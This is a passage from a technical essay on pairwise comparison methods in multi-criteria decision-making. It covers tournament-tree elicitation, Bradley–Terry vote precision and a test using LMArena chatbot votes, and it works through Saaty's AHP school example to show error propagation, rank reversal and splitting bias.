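Connecting *m* items takes at least *m* − 1 comparisons, and any set of that size which connects them is a tree. *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making* (García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira, 2025) uses this minimum by running a knockout tournament, so 15 items need 14 comparisons instead of the 105 needed to compare every pair. In each match, the person picks the better item and places blank cards between the two to show how much better it is. The size of the difference is the number of cards plus one.

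In the paper's example, a colleague compared four films. She put *Back to the Future* 2 units above *The Matrix*, and she put *The Batman* 1 unit above *Rocky*. In the final, she put *Back to the Future* 4 units above *The Batman*. The other three differences follow by addition and subtraction. *Back to the Future* is 5 units above *Rocky*, and *The Matrix* is 2 above *The Batman* and 3 above *Rocky*. On a scale from 0 to 1, *Back to the Future* scores 1, *The Matrix* 0.6, *The Batman* 0.2 and *Rocky* 0.

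García-Zamora et al. prove that the completed table is always consistent, which they present as an advantage. Any three numbers would produce a consistent table, however, so people couldn't detect a mistaken answer from the table alone. Suppose the colleague answered 4 units in the final but meant 1. *The Batman* would then belong 1 unit above *The Matrix*, not 2 units below it. The researchers' web tool shows people the finished ranking and lets them change it, so they can correct an error if they notice that the result looks wrong.

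In general, the number of independent checks is the number of comparisons minus (*m* − 1). A tree has none, the officer's ring has one, and a full set of comparisons among eight items has 21. These checks also make it possible to estimate *s* from the judgments themselves, or to separate the part that fits a ranking from the part that is inconsistent around loops. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek estimate *s*² by adding up the squared gaps between fitted and judged log ratios and dividing by the number of checks. For the officer's ring this gives an *s* of about 0.35, although an estimate from a single check is very rough. For a tree the formula is undefined, because it divides zero by zero.

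The film example would have its first check if the colleague also compared *The Matrix* directly with *The Batman*. Her answer should be close to 2.

Trees also differ in precision. With one judgment per link and eight items, the worst pair has a variance of 7*s*² on a path, 5*s*² in a knockout and 2*s*² on a star. The knockout is more precise for items near the top, since the winner is at most three links from any other item.

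### Yes-or-no answers

So far every judgment has been a number, with the same variance whether the two items are close or far apart. When judges only say which item is better, each answer gives less information about the ratio of the items' merits the further apart they are. In the Bradley–Terry model, an item with *r* times the merit of another wins with probability *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*), and one answer carries *p*(1 − *p*) of Fisher information about the logarithm of *r*. This is 0.25 for equal items, 0.09 when one has nine times the merit of the other, and less than 0.01 when it has a hundred times. If nearly everybody prefers the nets to the library, one more vote for the nets does little to show whether the true ratio is 50 or 500.

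The resistance of one vote is the reciprocal of its information, *r* + 2 + 1/*r*, which is 4 for equal items and about 102 for a ratio of 100. The best pattern of comparisons therefore depends on the values of the items as well as the shape of the graph. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) bases its error bounds on the Fisher information, a version of the Laplacian that weights each link by *p*(1 − *p*), because this matrix accounts for both.

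For numerical judgments with a fixed *s*, a direct comparison is always more precise than a chain with one judgment per link. For votes, a chain can be more precise even with the same total number of votes. Suppose the true ratio between two items is 1,024 and 1,000 votes are available.

| Use of 1,000 votes | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 2.8 |
| Ten links, each a ratio of 2 | 2.0 |
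| Three links, each a ratio of about 10 | 1.4 |

The figure for the direct comparison understates the error, because there is a 38% chance that the weaker item wins no votes, which makes the estimated ratio infinite. Three links give a smaller error than ten because votes between items a factor of ten apart are still fairly informative, and there are fewer errors to add up. A chain does require suitable items between the two being compared.

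In *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) work out when a chain is the best design, judged by the joint uncertainty of all the values. They prove that if an optimal design uses only *m* − 1 pairs, those pairs must form a path. The path is optimal when, for every pair of items, the resistances of the links between them add up to no more than the resistance of a direct vote. For items evenly spaced in log value, this happens once each is worth at least 2.9 times the next, so that the better neighbour wins at least about 74% of the time. Using this result requires a rough idea of the values in advance, for example from a small trial survey. Because an optimal path is still a tree, it leaves no way to check whether the Bradley–Terry model fits.

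*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that, apart from constant factors, the error depends on the number of items and comparisons in the same way for votes as for numerical judgments. The proof assumes a limit on how far apart the items can be, because without one the possible error is unbounded. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that with many votes per link, the error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's error bound grows in proportion to √*n* for a path or a ring of *n* items, but does not grow with *n* for a star, a grid or a well-connected random graph.

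These results improved on the analysis of an earlier method. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) scores each item by the share of time a random walker spends there, when the walker is more likely to move to items that beat the current one. The paper shows that the number of comparisons needed depends on the *spectral gap*, which measures how quickly such a walk spreads through the graph. Its bound was very pessimistic for badly connected graphs. For two dense clusters joined by a long line, it grew as *n*^3.5, compared with √*n* in the later analysis.

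### A test with chatbot votes

In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) tested how the pattern of comparisons affects error. They used votes from LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers from different AI models. They took the 30 models with the most votes and drew two samples of the same size but with different patterns of comparisons.

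Both samples began with 150 votes, in which each model was compared with ten others. Ten further steps each added 150 votes, for a total of 1,650 per sample. Under *local repetition*, the researchers divided the models at random into ten groups of three and spent all the new votes on pairs within a group. Under *global linking*, they spent each step's votes on ten random pairings of all 30 models. Every model was compared equally often in both samples, but under local repetition at most 150 of the votes connected different groups.

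The test had no true scores to compare with, so in each of 200 trials Yang and Ma set aside 20% of the votes and calculated reference scores from them. They then measured the largest gap between any model's estimated score and its reference score. Global linking did better than local repetition, both with Rank Centrality and with maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

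They summarize each pattern by its *algebraic connectivity*, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which is low when few comparisons connect one part of the graph to the rest. At 1,650 votes, the median was 8.0 for local repetition and 95.0 for global linking. Yang and Ma prove that the largest error is at most proportional to one over the square root of this number, apart from logarithmic factors and the range of the scores. This upper bound is about 3.5 times as tight for global linking with the same number of votes, though the actual errors may differ by less.

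The reference scores came from the same website, so the test measures only random error in the votes. If LMArena's voters share a preference for long or flattering answers, that preference affects both the estimates and the reference scores. Global linking also depends on people being able to compare any two models. If they can compare only similar items, the graph stays close to a path no matter how many votes they cast.

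## How the Analytic Hierarchy Process combines local weights

In AHP, judges compare every pair of options under each criterion, and every pair of criteria under the overall goal. An example from Saaty's 1977 paper shows how the method turns these judgments into a ranking. His wife and teenage son compared three high schools, A, B and C, on six criteria "in a substantial debate".

### From judgments to weights

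Judges answer on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 weak importance of one item over the other, 5 strong, 7 demonstrated and 9 absolute. Even numbers are compromises between neighboring levels. Saaty tested this scale against 25 others in five applications, and it gave the most accurate weights on the whole, though not always the most consistent judgments. Whole numbers are coarse at the bottom of the scale, so a judge who thinks the ratio is 1.5 has to enter 1 or 2. This adds a log error of at least 0.29, close to the typical random error of 0.3 used in the examples above.

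The judge gives one number per pair, and its reciprocal goes in the opposite cell. These are the family's judgments about learning:

| Learning | A | B | C | Local weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.16 |
| **B** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.59 |
| **C** | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

One of two common ways to get the weights is the *geometric-mean method*, which multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of items. Here the cube roots are 0.55, 2.08 and 0.87, and dividing each by their total gives the weights in the last column. When judges compare every pair, this method gives the same weights as fitting the log ratios by least squares.

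Saaty's own method uses the table's *principal eigenvector*. Multiplying each number in a row by the weight of its column and adding the results gives that row's sum. The weights are right when every row's sum is the same multiple, λ, of that row's own weight. For school A the sum is 0.157 + 0.594/3 + 0.249/2 = 0.480, which is 3.05 times A's weight of 0.157, and the other two rows also give 3.05. λ equals *n* if the judgments are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise.

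*Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) explains that the eigenvector and geometric mean methods always agree for three items but can disagree for four or more. The eigenvector ranking can also depend on whether the judge is asked how many times better or how many times worse each option is. In one example, with five options and a level of inconsistency that Saaty would accept, the eigenvector ranks the second option highest when the question is "how many times better", with a weight of 0.39 against 0.37. When the question is "how many times worse" and the judge gives exactly the reciprocal answers, it ranks the first option highest, with 0.41 against 0.36. The geometric mean gives the same ranking for both questions.

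The size of the ratios assigned to preferences can also affect the ranking. Astronauts testing designs for a lunar space station compared features in pairs and marked the more important one, and a NASA manual converted each mark to a ratio of 2. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, took six of these features and replaced every 2 with a 6. The eigenvector method then swapped the third- and fourth-ranked features, a table and a trash-removal system, although no preference had changed direction. The geometric mean rated the two features equal both times, and Mazurek and Calvo prove that it can never produce this kind of swap.

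In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009), the inventor of AHP and two colleagues defend the eigenvector by arguing that it accounts for indirect comparisons, such as A's advantage over C by way of B, while the geometric mean does not. That is hard to accept, because on a full table the geometric mean matches least squares, which averages over every spanning tree, including indirect routes. The choice between the two methods matters little when judgments are nearly consistent. In *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method*, Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada (2020) use a table's inconsistency to estimate how far apart the two sets of weights can be.

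### Combining the levels

The family also compared the six criteria with one another, and the schools' composite weights are calculated in the same way as those of the foundation's projects.

| Criterion | Criterion weight | A | B | C | Contribution to B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | +0.138 |
| Friends | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| School life | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.011 |
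| Vocational training | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.094 |
| College preparation | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.060 |
| Music classes | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.084 |
| **Composite** | | **0.37** | **0.38** | **0.25** | **+0.009** |

The local weights form a matrix *L*₃ with a row for each school and a column for each criterion, and the criteria weights form a column vector *L*₂. The composite weights are the product *L*₃*L*₂. Each additional level adds one matrix, so *h* levels give *L*ₕ*L*ₕ₋₁…*L*₂.

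B came out slightly ahead, but it charged nearly $1,600 a year and A was free, so the family chose A.

### Errors along a branch and across branches

The Analytic Hierarchy Process multiplies the weights along each branch of a hierarchy, so their errors compound as they do in a chain. In another of Saaty's examples, a student judged how her parents had influenced her well-being. One branch ran from well-being through self-respect and visible affection to her mother. Its weights were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.72, which multiply to 0.30. If each weight has an independent error of 10%, the product has an error of about √3 × 10%, or 17%. If all three weights were 10% too high, the product would be 33% too high. But the weights under one heading must add up to 1, so if some are too high, others are too low.

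Across branches the products add up, and independent errors partly cancel. Let *W* be a criterion's weight, *X* an option's local weight under that criterion, and σ the standard deviation of the error in each. Then the variance of the option's composite weight is approximately

ΣW²σ²ₓ + ΣX²σ²_w,

where each sum runs over the criteria. The first sum comes from errors in the local weights and the second from errors in the criteria weights.

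If every weight has an independent 10% error, each branch's product in the school example is off by about 14%. The formula gives smaller errors for the composite weights, 6.4% for school A and 8.6% for school B. B's error is larger because half of its composite weight comes from learning, so errors across the branches cancel less.

The formula assumes small, independent errors. If the judge likes school B and overstates all its local weights by 10%, B's composite weight is 10% too high, however many criteria there are. The formula also leaves out a term, Σσ²ₓσ²_w, which is negligible for 10% errors but adds an eighth to the variance for 50% errors. Since weights that add up to 1 cannot vary independently, the formula is only a rough guide even with a careful judge.

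It can be more misleading when comparing two options. Their local weights come from separate judgments, but they share criteria weights. If learning's weight is too high by 0.05, B's lead over A is too high by 0.05 × (0.59 − 0.16), or 0.022, which is more than the whole lead. More judgments about the schools would not reduce this error. It would disappear only if the two schools had the same local weight for learning, as they do for friends.

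### How secure was school B's lead?

Suppose the local weights are exactly right and each criterion weight has an independent error of 10%. The error in B's lead then has a standard deviation of 0.0196, which is 10% of the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the table's last column. The lead is only 0.0092, or 0.47 standard deviations, so A and B would change places about 32% of the time. Rescaling the criteria weights to add up to 1 does not affect this figure, because it multiplies both schools' scores by the same factor.

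Adding independent 10% errors to the local weights, before rescaling them, raises the chance of a reversal to 37%. The errors in the family's criteria weights were probably much larger than 10%. Saaty reports a λ of 7.49 for the criteria, where perfect consistency would give 6. If the inconsistency is all random error, the gaps between the 15 judgments and the least-squares fit imply an *s* of about 0.9, so a single judgment was typically off by a factor of 2.4. Comparing all pairs reduces the error in each criterion weight to roughly a third. With errors of that size, the chance of a reversal is about 45%.

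It is easier to check how far one number would have to move to change the ranking. If the weight of learning fell from 0.32 to just under 0.30 and the others stayed the same, A would win. Ivanco, Hou and Michaeli (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis Method to Address User Disparities in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, automate such checks with partial derivatives, which identify the comparisons and judges that most affect a group's final ranking. This shows people which judgments to revisit, although many small errors together can also change a ranking.

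### Studies of uncertainty in AHP

Zahir and Paulson (1995), in *Consequences of uncertainty in the analytic hierarchy process*, simulated hierarchies of different sizes with uncertain pairwise judgments. Uncertainty in the final ranking decreased as they added options or levels, which they partly attribute to the central limit theorem. Adding options puts more comparisons behind each weight, and adding levels gives more branches to average over. Both effects depend on independent errors, so the result doesn't justify adding levels when one person's biases affect judgments throughout the hierarchy.

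Van den Honert gets a similar result without simulation. In the multiplicative version of AHP, an option's final score is the product of its local scores, each raised to the power of the criterion's weight. The logarithm of the score is therefore a weighted sum of the judged log ratios, and its variance follows directly. For four options and five equally important criteria, independent judgments with an *s* of 0.3 give a final score that is typically off by 6%, compared with 35% for a single judgment. But Van den Honert assumes that the criteria weights are known exactly. In the school example with 10% errors everywhere, that assumption would remove about half the variance in B's lead.

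Researchers also disagree about how to measure the chance of a reversal. In 1987 Saaty and Luis Vargas asked judges for a range instead of a single ratio, drew random values from the ranges, and recalculated the eigenvector each time. They then checked how much the resulting intervals for two options overlapped. Stam and Duarte Silva (1994), in *Stochastic Judgments in the AHP*, object that the method derives probabilities from ranges that the judges never meant as probabilities. Van den Honert explains that it also treats the options' weights as independent, and that the answer depends on the confidence level chosen for the intervals.

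Stam and Duarte Silva instead use 2*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that one option scores higher than the other. This is the chance that two independent rounds of judgments would put the options in different orders. It is highest, at 50%, when the options are equally likely to score higher. For the schools with 10% errors in the criteria weights, it is 44%, higher than the 32% above because either round could be the one that puts A first.

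These methods need an estimate of the error in each judgment. Webb (2018), in *Estimating Uncertainty Attributable to Inconsistent Pairwise Comparisons in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, estimates this error from the inconsistency of each table and carries it through the weighted sum with standard error-propagation formulas. One version calculates the error of each weight separately. A simpler and less accurate version uses a single average relative error per table. Webb tested both by simulation, for eigenvector and geometric-mean weights. Because the estimates are based on inconsistency, they miss consistent errors, such as a mistaken view of one school.

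### Rank reversal from normalization

Most criticism of AHP concerns a problem usually called *rank reversal*, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. Unlike the changes in order described so far, which came from errors in the judgments, rank reversal can happen even when every judgment is correct.

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, first pointed out the problem, using an example in which the new option is a copy of an existing one. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give a similar example with three equally important criteria and scores out of 10.

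| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Composite weight | With a copy of option 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The copy also gets 0.29, so option 1 moves from second place to first. The cause is *normalization*, which divides each score by the column's total so that local weights add up to 1. The copy raises the total for criterion 1 from 11 to 20, but the total for criterion 2 only from 11 to 12. A point on criterion 1, where option 2 is strong, therefore loses almost half its value, while a point on criterion 2 loses much less. Inconsistent judgments cannot be the cause, because the scores are given directly.

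Saaty and his colleagues reply that a copy of an option can justify changing one's mind. They borrow an example of a woman who slightly prefers hat *a* to hat *b*. When the shop assistant finds a second hat identical to *a*, the woman may buy *b* to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. They conclude that ranks should be allowed to change when uniqueness matters.

This argument covers only options that have copies, but normalization affects the others as well. In the foundation example, the well scores 0.25 and the school meals 0.21. Adding two more projects identical to the mosquito nets lowers the well to 0.133 and the meals to 0.140, so the meals overtake the well even though neither project has a copy or has changed. A longer list of proposals is no reason to think that the well is worth less than the meals, although the foundation might reasonably care less about further health projects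 if it had already *funded* three net projects.

A criterion's weight has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the amounts being weighed. In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) calls AHP's rankings "arbitrary" because judges weight the criteria independently of the options below them. When the family said that learning was four times as important as music classes, they could have meant the total learning offered by all three schools, the learning at the best school, or something else. Dividing by the total assumes the first meaning. Dyer proposes combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, which ties each weight to a stated range of outcomes.

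AHP also has an *ideal mode*, which divides each local weight by the highest one under that criterion. In Ishizaka and Siraj's example, option 2 then stays ahead of option 1 whether or not the copy is included. In the school example, ideal mode gives B 0.39, A 0.34 and C 0.27, and independent 10% errors in the criteria weights would reverse A and B less than 1% of the time, instead of 32%. The judgments are the same in both cases, so how secure B's lead looks depends heavily on a normalization choice the family may never have considered.

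Ideal mode can still reverse ranks if a new option becomes the best under some criterion, or if someone removes the best one. Saaty and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original best option as the reference and letting new options score above 1. *PEJWAK* (2026) finds the same remedy for a different scoring method. In one test, adding an option that was worse than all the others on every criterion reversed the order of three pairs. Fixing the limits of each scale in advance prevents such reversals.

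Removing a criterion can also cause reversals, even if all the options score equally on it. Suppose the family had grouped friends and music classes under "social life", with a weight of 0.28 split equally between them. Removing friends, on which the schools tie, would give music the full 0.28. School A would then beat B by 0.42 to 0.34. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes preventing this by linking the criteria weights to the normalization, so that changing one adjusts the other. Saaty and colleagues blame the rescaling of the remaining weights, and recommend keeping the criterion in the hierarchy and giving every option a zero under it.

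Multiplying scores instead of adding them also solves the normalization problem, because rescaling a criterion changes every option's score by the same factor. Its drawback is that it favours balanced options. Ishizaka and Siraj describe someone who likes apples and pears equally. A bag of 5 apples and 4 pears scores 5 × 4 = 20, but a bag of 15 apples and 1 pear scores only 15, although it has 16 pieces of fruit and the first bag has 9.

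### Rank reversal from inconsistent judgments

Under a single criterion, dividing the options' weights by their total cannot reorder the options, because every weight is divided by the same number. Saaty proved that if the judgments are perfectly consistent, removing an option leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. Any rank reversal within a single comparison table must therefore come from inconsistent judgments.

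Ishizaka and Siraj give an example with five options, *a* to *e*. The judge prefers *b* to *a* by 2 to 1, but *a* has the highest weight, 0.34 against 0.31 for *b*. Removing *e* puts *b* first, with 0.42 against 0.34. This happens because the judge rated *a* as 4 times *e*, but rated *b* and *e* as equal. Comparing them through *e* therefore makes *a* worth 4 times *b*, while the direct judgment makes it worth half of *b*. When *e* is included, this indirect evidence is strong enough to put *a* ahead.

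The ranking of *a* and *b* also reverses under the geometric mean, which gives *a* 1.13 times the weight of *b* with *e* included and 0.83 times without it. Ideal mode would not prevent the reversal, because it only rescales the weights. The table still passes Saaty's usual consistency test, which averages over all the judgments and can miss a large contradiction among three of them.

Ishizaka and Siraj suggest warning judges about such contradictions while they are still filling in the table. Judges could then reconsider how *e* compares with *a* and *b*. If *a* really is 4 times as good as *e*, and *b* is only as good as *e*, then the direct comparison of *a* with *b* is wrong, and removing *e* from the list would replace a correct ranking with a wrong one.

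## Whether splitting a judgment adds or removes error

Splitting one judgment into ten parts doesn't necessarily add error if the parts are combined in a weighted sum, even though a chain of ten judgments is usually less precise than one direct judgment. The sum multiplies each part's error by that part's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the foundation's officer gives a project one overall score out of 100, and this *holistic judgment* is typically off by 10 points. Now suppose the officer instead scores four equally important aspects out of 100 and averages them. Each score is also typically off by 10 points, which moves the average by 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average is typically off by 2.5 × √4 = 5 points, half the error of the holistic judgment.

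### When splitting helps

Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, studied how random error builds up in weighted sums of this kind, compared it with the error in holistic judgments, and set out conditions under which splitting makes the scores more consistent. The error formula for AHP's composite weights shows where such conditions come from. If the weights *W* are known exactly and every part has an independent error of σ, the error in the total is σ√(Σ*W*²), or σ/√*N* with *N* equal weights.

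Splitting therefore helps as long as each part's error is less than √*N* times the holistic error. Four equal parts could each be almost twice as noisy as the holistic judgment and still give a less noisy total. Parts should usually be easier to judge than the whole, so this condition looks easy to meet.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit of splitting. The six criteria in Saaty's school example have weights from 0.03 to 0.32, which gives a total error of 0.47σ, compared with 0.41σ for six equal weights. If one criterion had nearly all the weight, judging the others separately would hardly reduce the error.

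The weights can also be wrong. *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992) assumes that each part is as noisy as a holistic judgment and that each weight has an error of σ/*N*. With two criteria, the total error can then range from 29% below the holistic error to 22% above it. Cho considers the upper end unlikely because it requires one criterion to have all the weight.

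Another reason that upper end is too pessimistic is that it assumes the option gets full marks on every criterion. Such an option scores 100 whatever the weights are, provided they add up to 1. Errors in the weights matter only when an option does better on some criteria than on others.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, because an officer who likes a project may overrate every aspect of it. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, four equal parts reduce the error to 69% of a single score's and twelve parts reduce it to 60%, but adding more parts can't bring it below 55%.

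### Experiments with repeated ratings

Researchers usually measure random error in value judgments by asking people to repeat them. In *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder (1992) had two groups evaluate options both holistically and in parts, then repeat both evaluations. One group's options had three attributes and the other's had five. In both groups, the weighted sums of the parts had significantly less random error than the holistic evaluations.

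The number of attributes made no significant difference. Going from three equal parts to five should reduce the error by 23%, all else being equal. An effect that modest is hard to detect between two different groups of people, and unequal weights or correlated errors would make it smaller.

Morera and Budescu (2001), in *Random error reduction in analytic hierarchies*, compared ordinary AHP judgments, which are split by criterion, with a holistic version in which people consider all the criteria at once. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz's error formulas also worked for AHP, and the split judgments were more consistent than the holistic ones.

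Holistic judgments can be reliable, though. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people directly rated the outcomes of air pollution policies, which differed in cost to consumers, illness and deaths. Their ratings were quite stable over two weeks. There may have been little error for splitting to remove, since people had only three attributes to consider.

Cho's experiment tested different amounts of splitting on the same people. Twenty-four students at Virginia Tech rated six hypothetical jobs, each described by twelve facts. One job paid $31,000 in New York City, for example, with 45-hour weeks and ten trips a year. Every student rated the jobs in four ways:

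| Level | What the students scored |
|---|---|
| 0 | Overall value |
| 1 | 3 attributes: work, compensation and outlook |
| 2 | 6 attributes, such as salary, benefits and security |
| 3 | 12 attributes, such as stress, travel and job growth |

The students scored each job from 0 to 100 on each attribute. To set the weights, they gave the least important attribute 10 points and rated the others relative to it, so an attribute twice as important got 20. Each student used the four levels in a different order. About two weeks later they repeated the whole procedure, with instructions not to try to match their earlier answers.

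Cho measured the average change in a job's total score between the two sessions. This change was significantly smaller at the more detailed levels, and each further level of detail reduced it by less. The correlation between each student's two sets of six scores did not change significantly with the level of detail.

### Steadier scores, but not a steadier order

These two results are compatible because averaging can shrink the real differences between jobs as well as the random error. Suppose the true overall scores vary between jobs with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random error has a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between sessions is then the true variance divided by the total variance, or 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8.

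Suppose a student scores four equally important attributes, each with the same spread and error. If a job that is good on one attribute is no more likely to be good on another, its strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. The spread of the totals then falls to 10 points and the error to 5, and the correlation is still 0.8.

| | One overall score | Four parts, unrelated merits | Four parts, shared merits |
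|---|---|---|---|
| True spread between jobs | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Random error | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Average change between sessions | 11.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Correlation between sessions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In the middle column the scores are twice as steady, but two jobs are just as likely to change places as before. The order becomes steadier only if a job that is good in one respect tends to be good in the others, as in the last column. Real job offers often involve trade-offs, such as higher pay for longer hours, which would bring the totals even closer together.

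Errors that move several scores together have a similar effect. A student who is more generous in the second session might add 8 points to every job, which changes the scores but not their order or their correlation. The air pollution study found strongly correlated errors between successive ratings when people ranked the outcomes before scoring them. Someone who sets one score too high after ranking the options has to set the scores above it higher too.

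Cho's test may also have been too small to detect an improvement. A correlation calculated from six jobs is very imprecise, and averaging over 24 students only partly reduces that imprecision. If the true correlation had risen from 0.80 to 0.85, the experiment could easily have missed it.

Still, the result is a reason not to measure the benefit of splitting in points, because error matters to a ranking only relative to the gaps between the options.

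A repeatable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. A student who looks only at salary will rank the jobs the same way every time. Cho describes a 1980 experiment by Gordon Pitz and colleagues in which people's overall ratings of apartments changed less with differences between the apartments than weighted sums did. If holistic raters overlook relevant information, splitting the judgment can improve a ranking without making it more repeatable.

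### How far to split

With equal weights and independent errors, splitting a judgment into two attributes reduces its error by 29%. A third attribute reduces it by a further 18%, a fourth by 13% and a fifth by about 10%. Cho suggests stopping when another attribute would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 10% gives five attributes, and a threshold of 5% gives ten.

A longer list of criteria also gives people more chances to leave something out, include something irrelevant or count the same thing twice. If the students had scored both "salary" and "ability to afford a house", for example, pay would have counted twice. Repeating the ratings would not reveal this, because the double counting would be the same each time. Cho expects the total error to fall at first as people add detail, then rise as these mistakes outweigh the reduction in noise. In 1977 the psychologist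 Ward Edwards offered the rule of thumb that eight dimensions are plenty and fifteen are too many.

### Splitting bias

Dividing a criterion also tends to increase its total weight, an effect known as *splitting bias*. Cho describes a 1983 experiment in which the decision researcher Martin Weber asked people to evaluate cars on either four or five attributes. The longer list replaced cost per mile with two attributes, depreciation per mile and yearly operating costs. The two groups gave the shared attributes the same relative weights, but the two cost attributes together got significantly more weight than cost per mile did.

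Because people chose which list to use, those who already cared more about cost may have preferred the list with more detail about it. A later experiment by Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt (1988) provides stronger evidence. They asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four or six attributes. An objective got more total weight when it was divided, and the researchers concluded that the effect persists across objectives, groups of people and ways of expressing the weights.

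One possible explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose there are four criteria, the correct weight for cost is 0.25, and people settle halfway between the correct weights and equal ones. Cost then gets 0.25, since its correct and equal weights are the same. If cost is split into two criteria, there are five in total, and equal weights would give the cost pair 0.40. Halfway between 0.25 and 0.40 is 0.325, so the weight on cost rises by 30% although nobody's values have changed.

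The larger weight might not be a mistake, since more detail can remind people of aspects they had overlooked. But this can't fully justify the effect, because if cost or safety gains weight whenever it is divided, the final weights depend on which criterion the designer happened to describe in more detail.

The family in Saaty's example could have chosen a different school for this reason. School B beat school A by 0.38 to 0.37. Suppose they had divided music classes into instrument lessons and choir, and given each a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.07. The table shows the result if the schools' scores stay the same and the other weights shrink in proportion. It also shows the result if they had divided learning instead and given each half 0.20 rather than 0.16.

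| Criteria | Weight of the divided criterion | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | – | 0.37 | **0.38** |
| Music divided in two | 0.14 → 0.20 | **0.39** | 0.36 |
| Learning divided in two | 0.32 → 0.40 | 0.34 | **0.40** |

Dividing music changes B's lead by 0.042, about twice the typical error from independent 10% errors in the criteria weights. Asking more people would not reduce this bias, because they would all see the same list.

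### Flat and hierarchical weighting

People can weight a divided criterion in two ways. In *flat weighting*, they compare all the lowest-level criteria with one another, and the weight of a branch is the sum of its parts' weights. In *hierarchical weighting*, which AHP uses, they first weight the main branches and then divide each branch's weight among its parts. William Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and Richard John (1987), and later Mari Pöyhönen and Raimo Hämäläinen, found that the two methods give different weights.

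A bias towards equal weights would produce such a difference. Suppose the foundation divides health into three equally important parts and leaves education whole, and its board again sets weights halfway between the correct ones and equal ones.

| Correct weights (health, education) | Flat weighting | Hierarchical weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.625, 0.375 |

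Flat weighting overweights health in the first row because three of the four criteria are about health. Hierarchical weighting overweights education in the second row because education is one of two branches. If the board is prone to this bias, neither method is right in both cases, and choosing the better one would require already knowing the correct weights.

### Possible corrections

The simplest check is to ask for the weight of the whole criterion as well as the weights of its parts. If the family gives music 0.14 as a whole but a total of 0.20 when it is split into two parts, they can discuss which figure they mean. Setting the total first and then dividing it would keep music at 0.14, so school B would still win, but the 0.14 could be wrong for the reason shown in the last table.

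Giving every criterion the same weight avoids the need to judge weights, but it maximizes the effect of splitting. Dividing one of four criteria in two raises its total share from 0.25 to 0.40. Equal weights within each branch avoid this problem only if the branch weights are sound.

Another option is to give different people different lists and average the results. If half the family had used the list that divides music and half the list that divides learning, the average scores would be 0.37 for A and 0.38 for B, the same as with the original list. The two biases offset each other almost exactly here, but with other divisions they might not. The original list is not neutral either, because someone had to decide how finely to divide its criteria.

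Researchers can also avoid asking for weights by estimating them from holistic ratings. In the air pollution study, weighted sums fitted to people's direct ratings very accurately predicted the ratings they gave two weeks earlier or later. Fitting one set of weights to many ratings averages out much of the random error, but it keeps the raters' oversights. If they ignored illness when rating the policies, its fitted weight would be close to zero.

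## When comparisons form a cycle

A weighted sum always produces a ranking because it gives each option a single number, but direct comparisons can form a cycle. For example, a judge might prefer the nets to the well, the well to the school meals, and the school meals to the nets. Careless answers can cause a cycle, but one can also occur when the judge answers every question sensibly. Repeating the questions removes only some kinds of cycle.

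### Noise

Suppose a judge cannot tell three projects apart and flips a coin for each pair. Of the eight possible outcomes, six give a ranking and two give a cycle, one in each direction, so the judge produces a cycle one time in four. Ten such projects contain 120 groups of three, and about 30 of those would be cycles.

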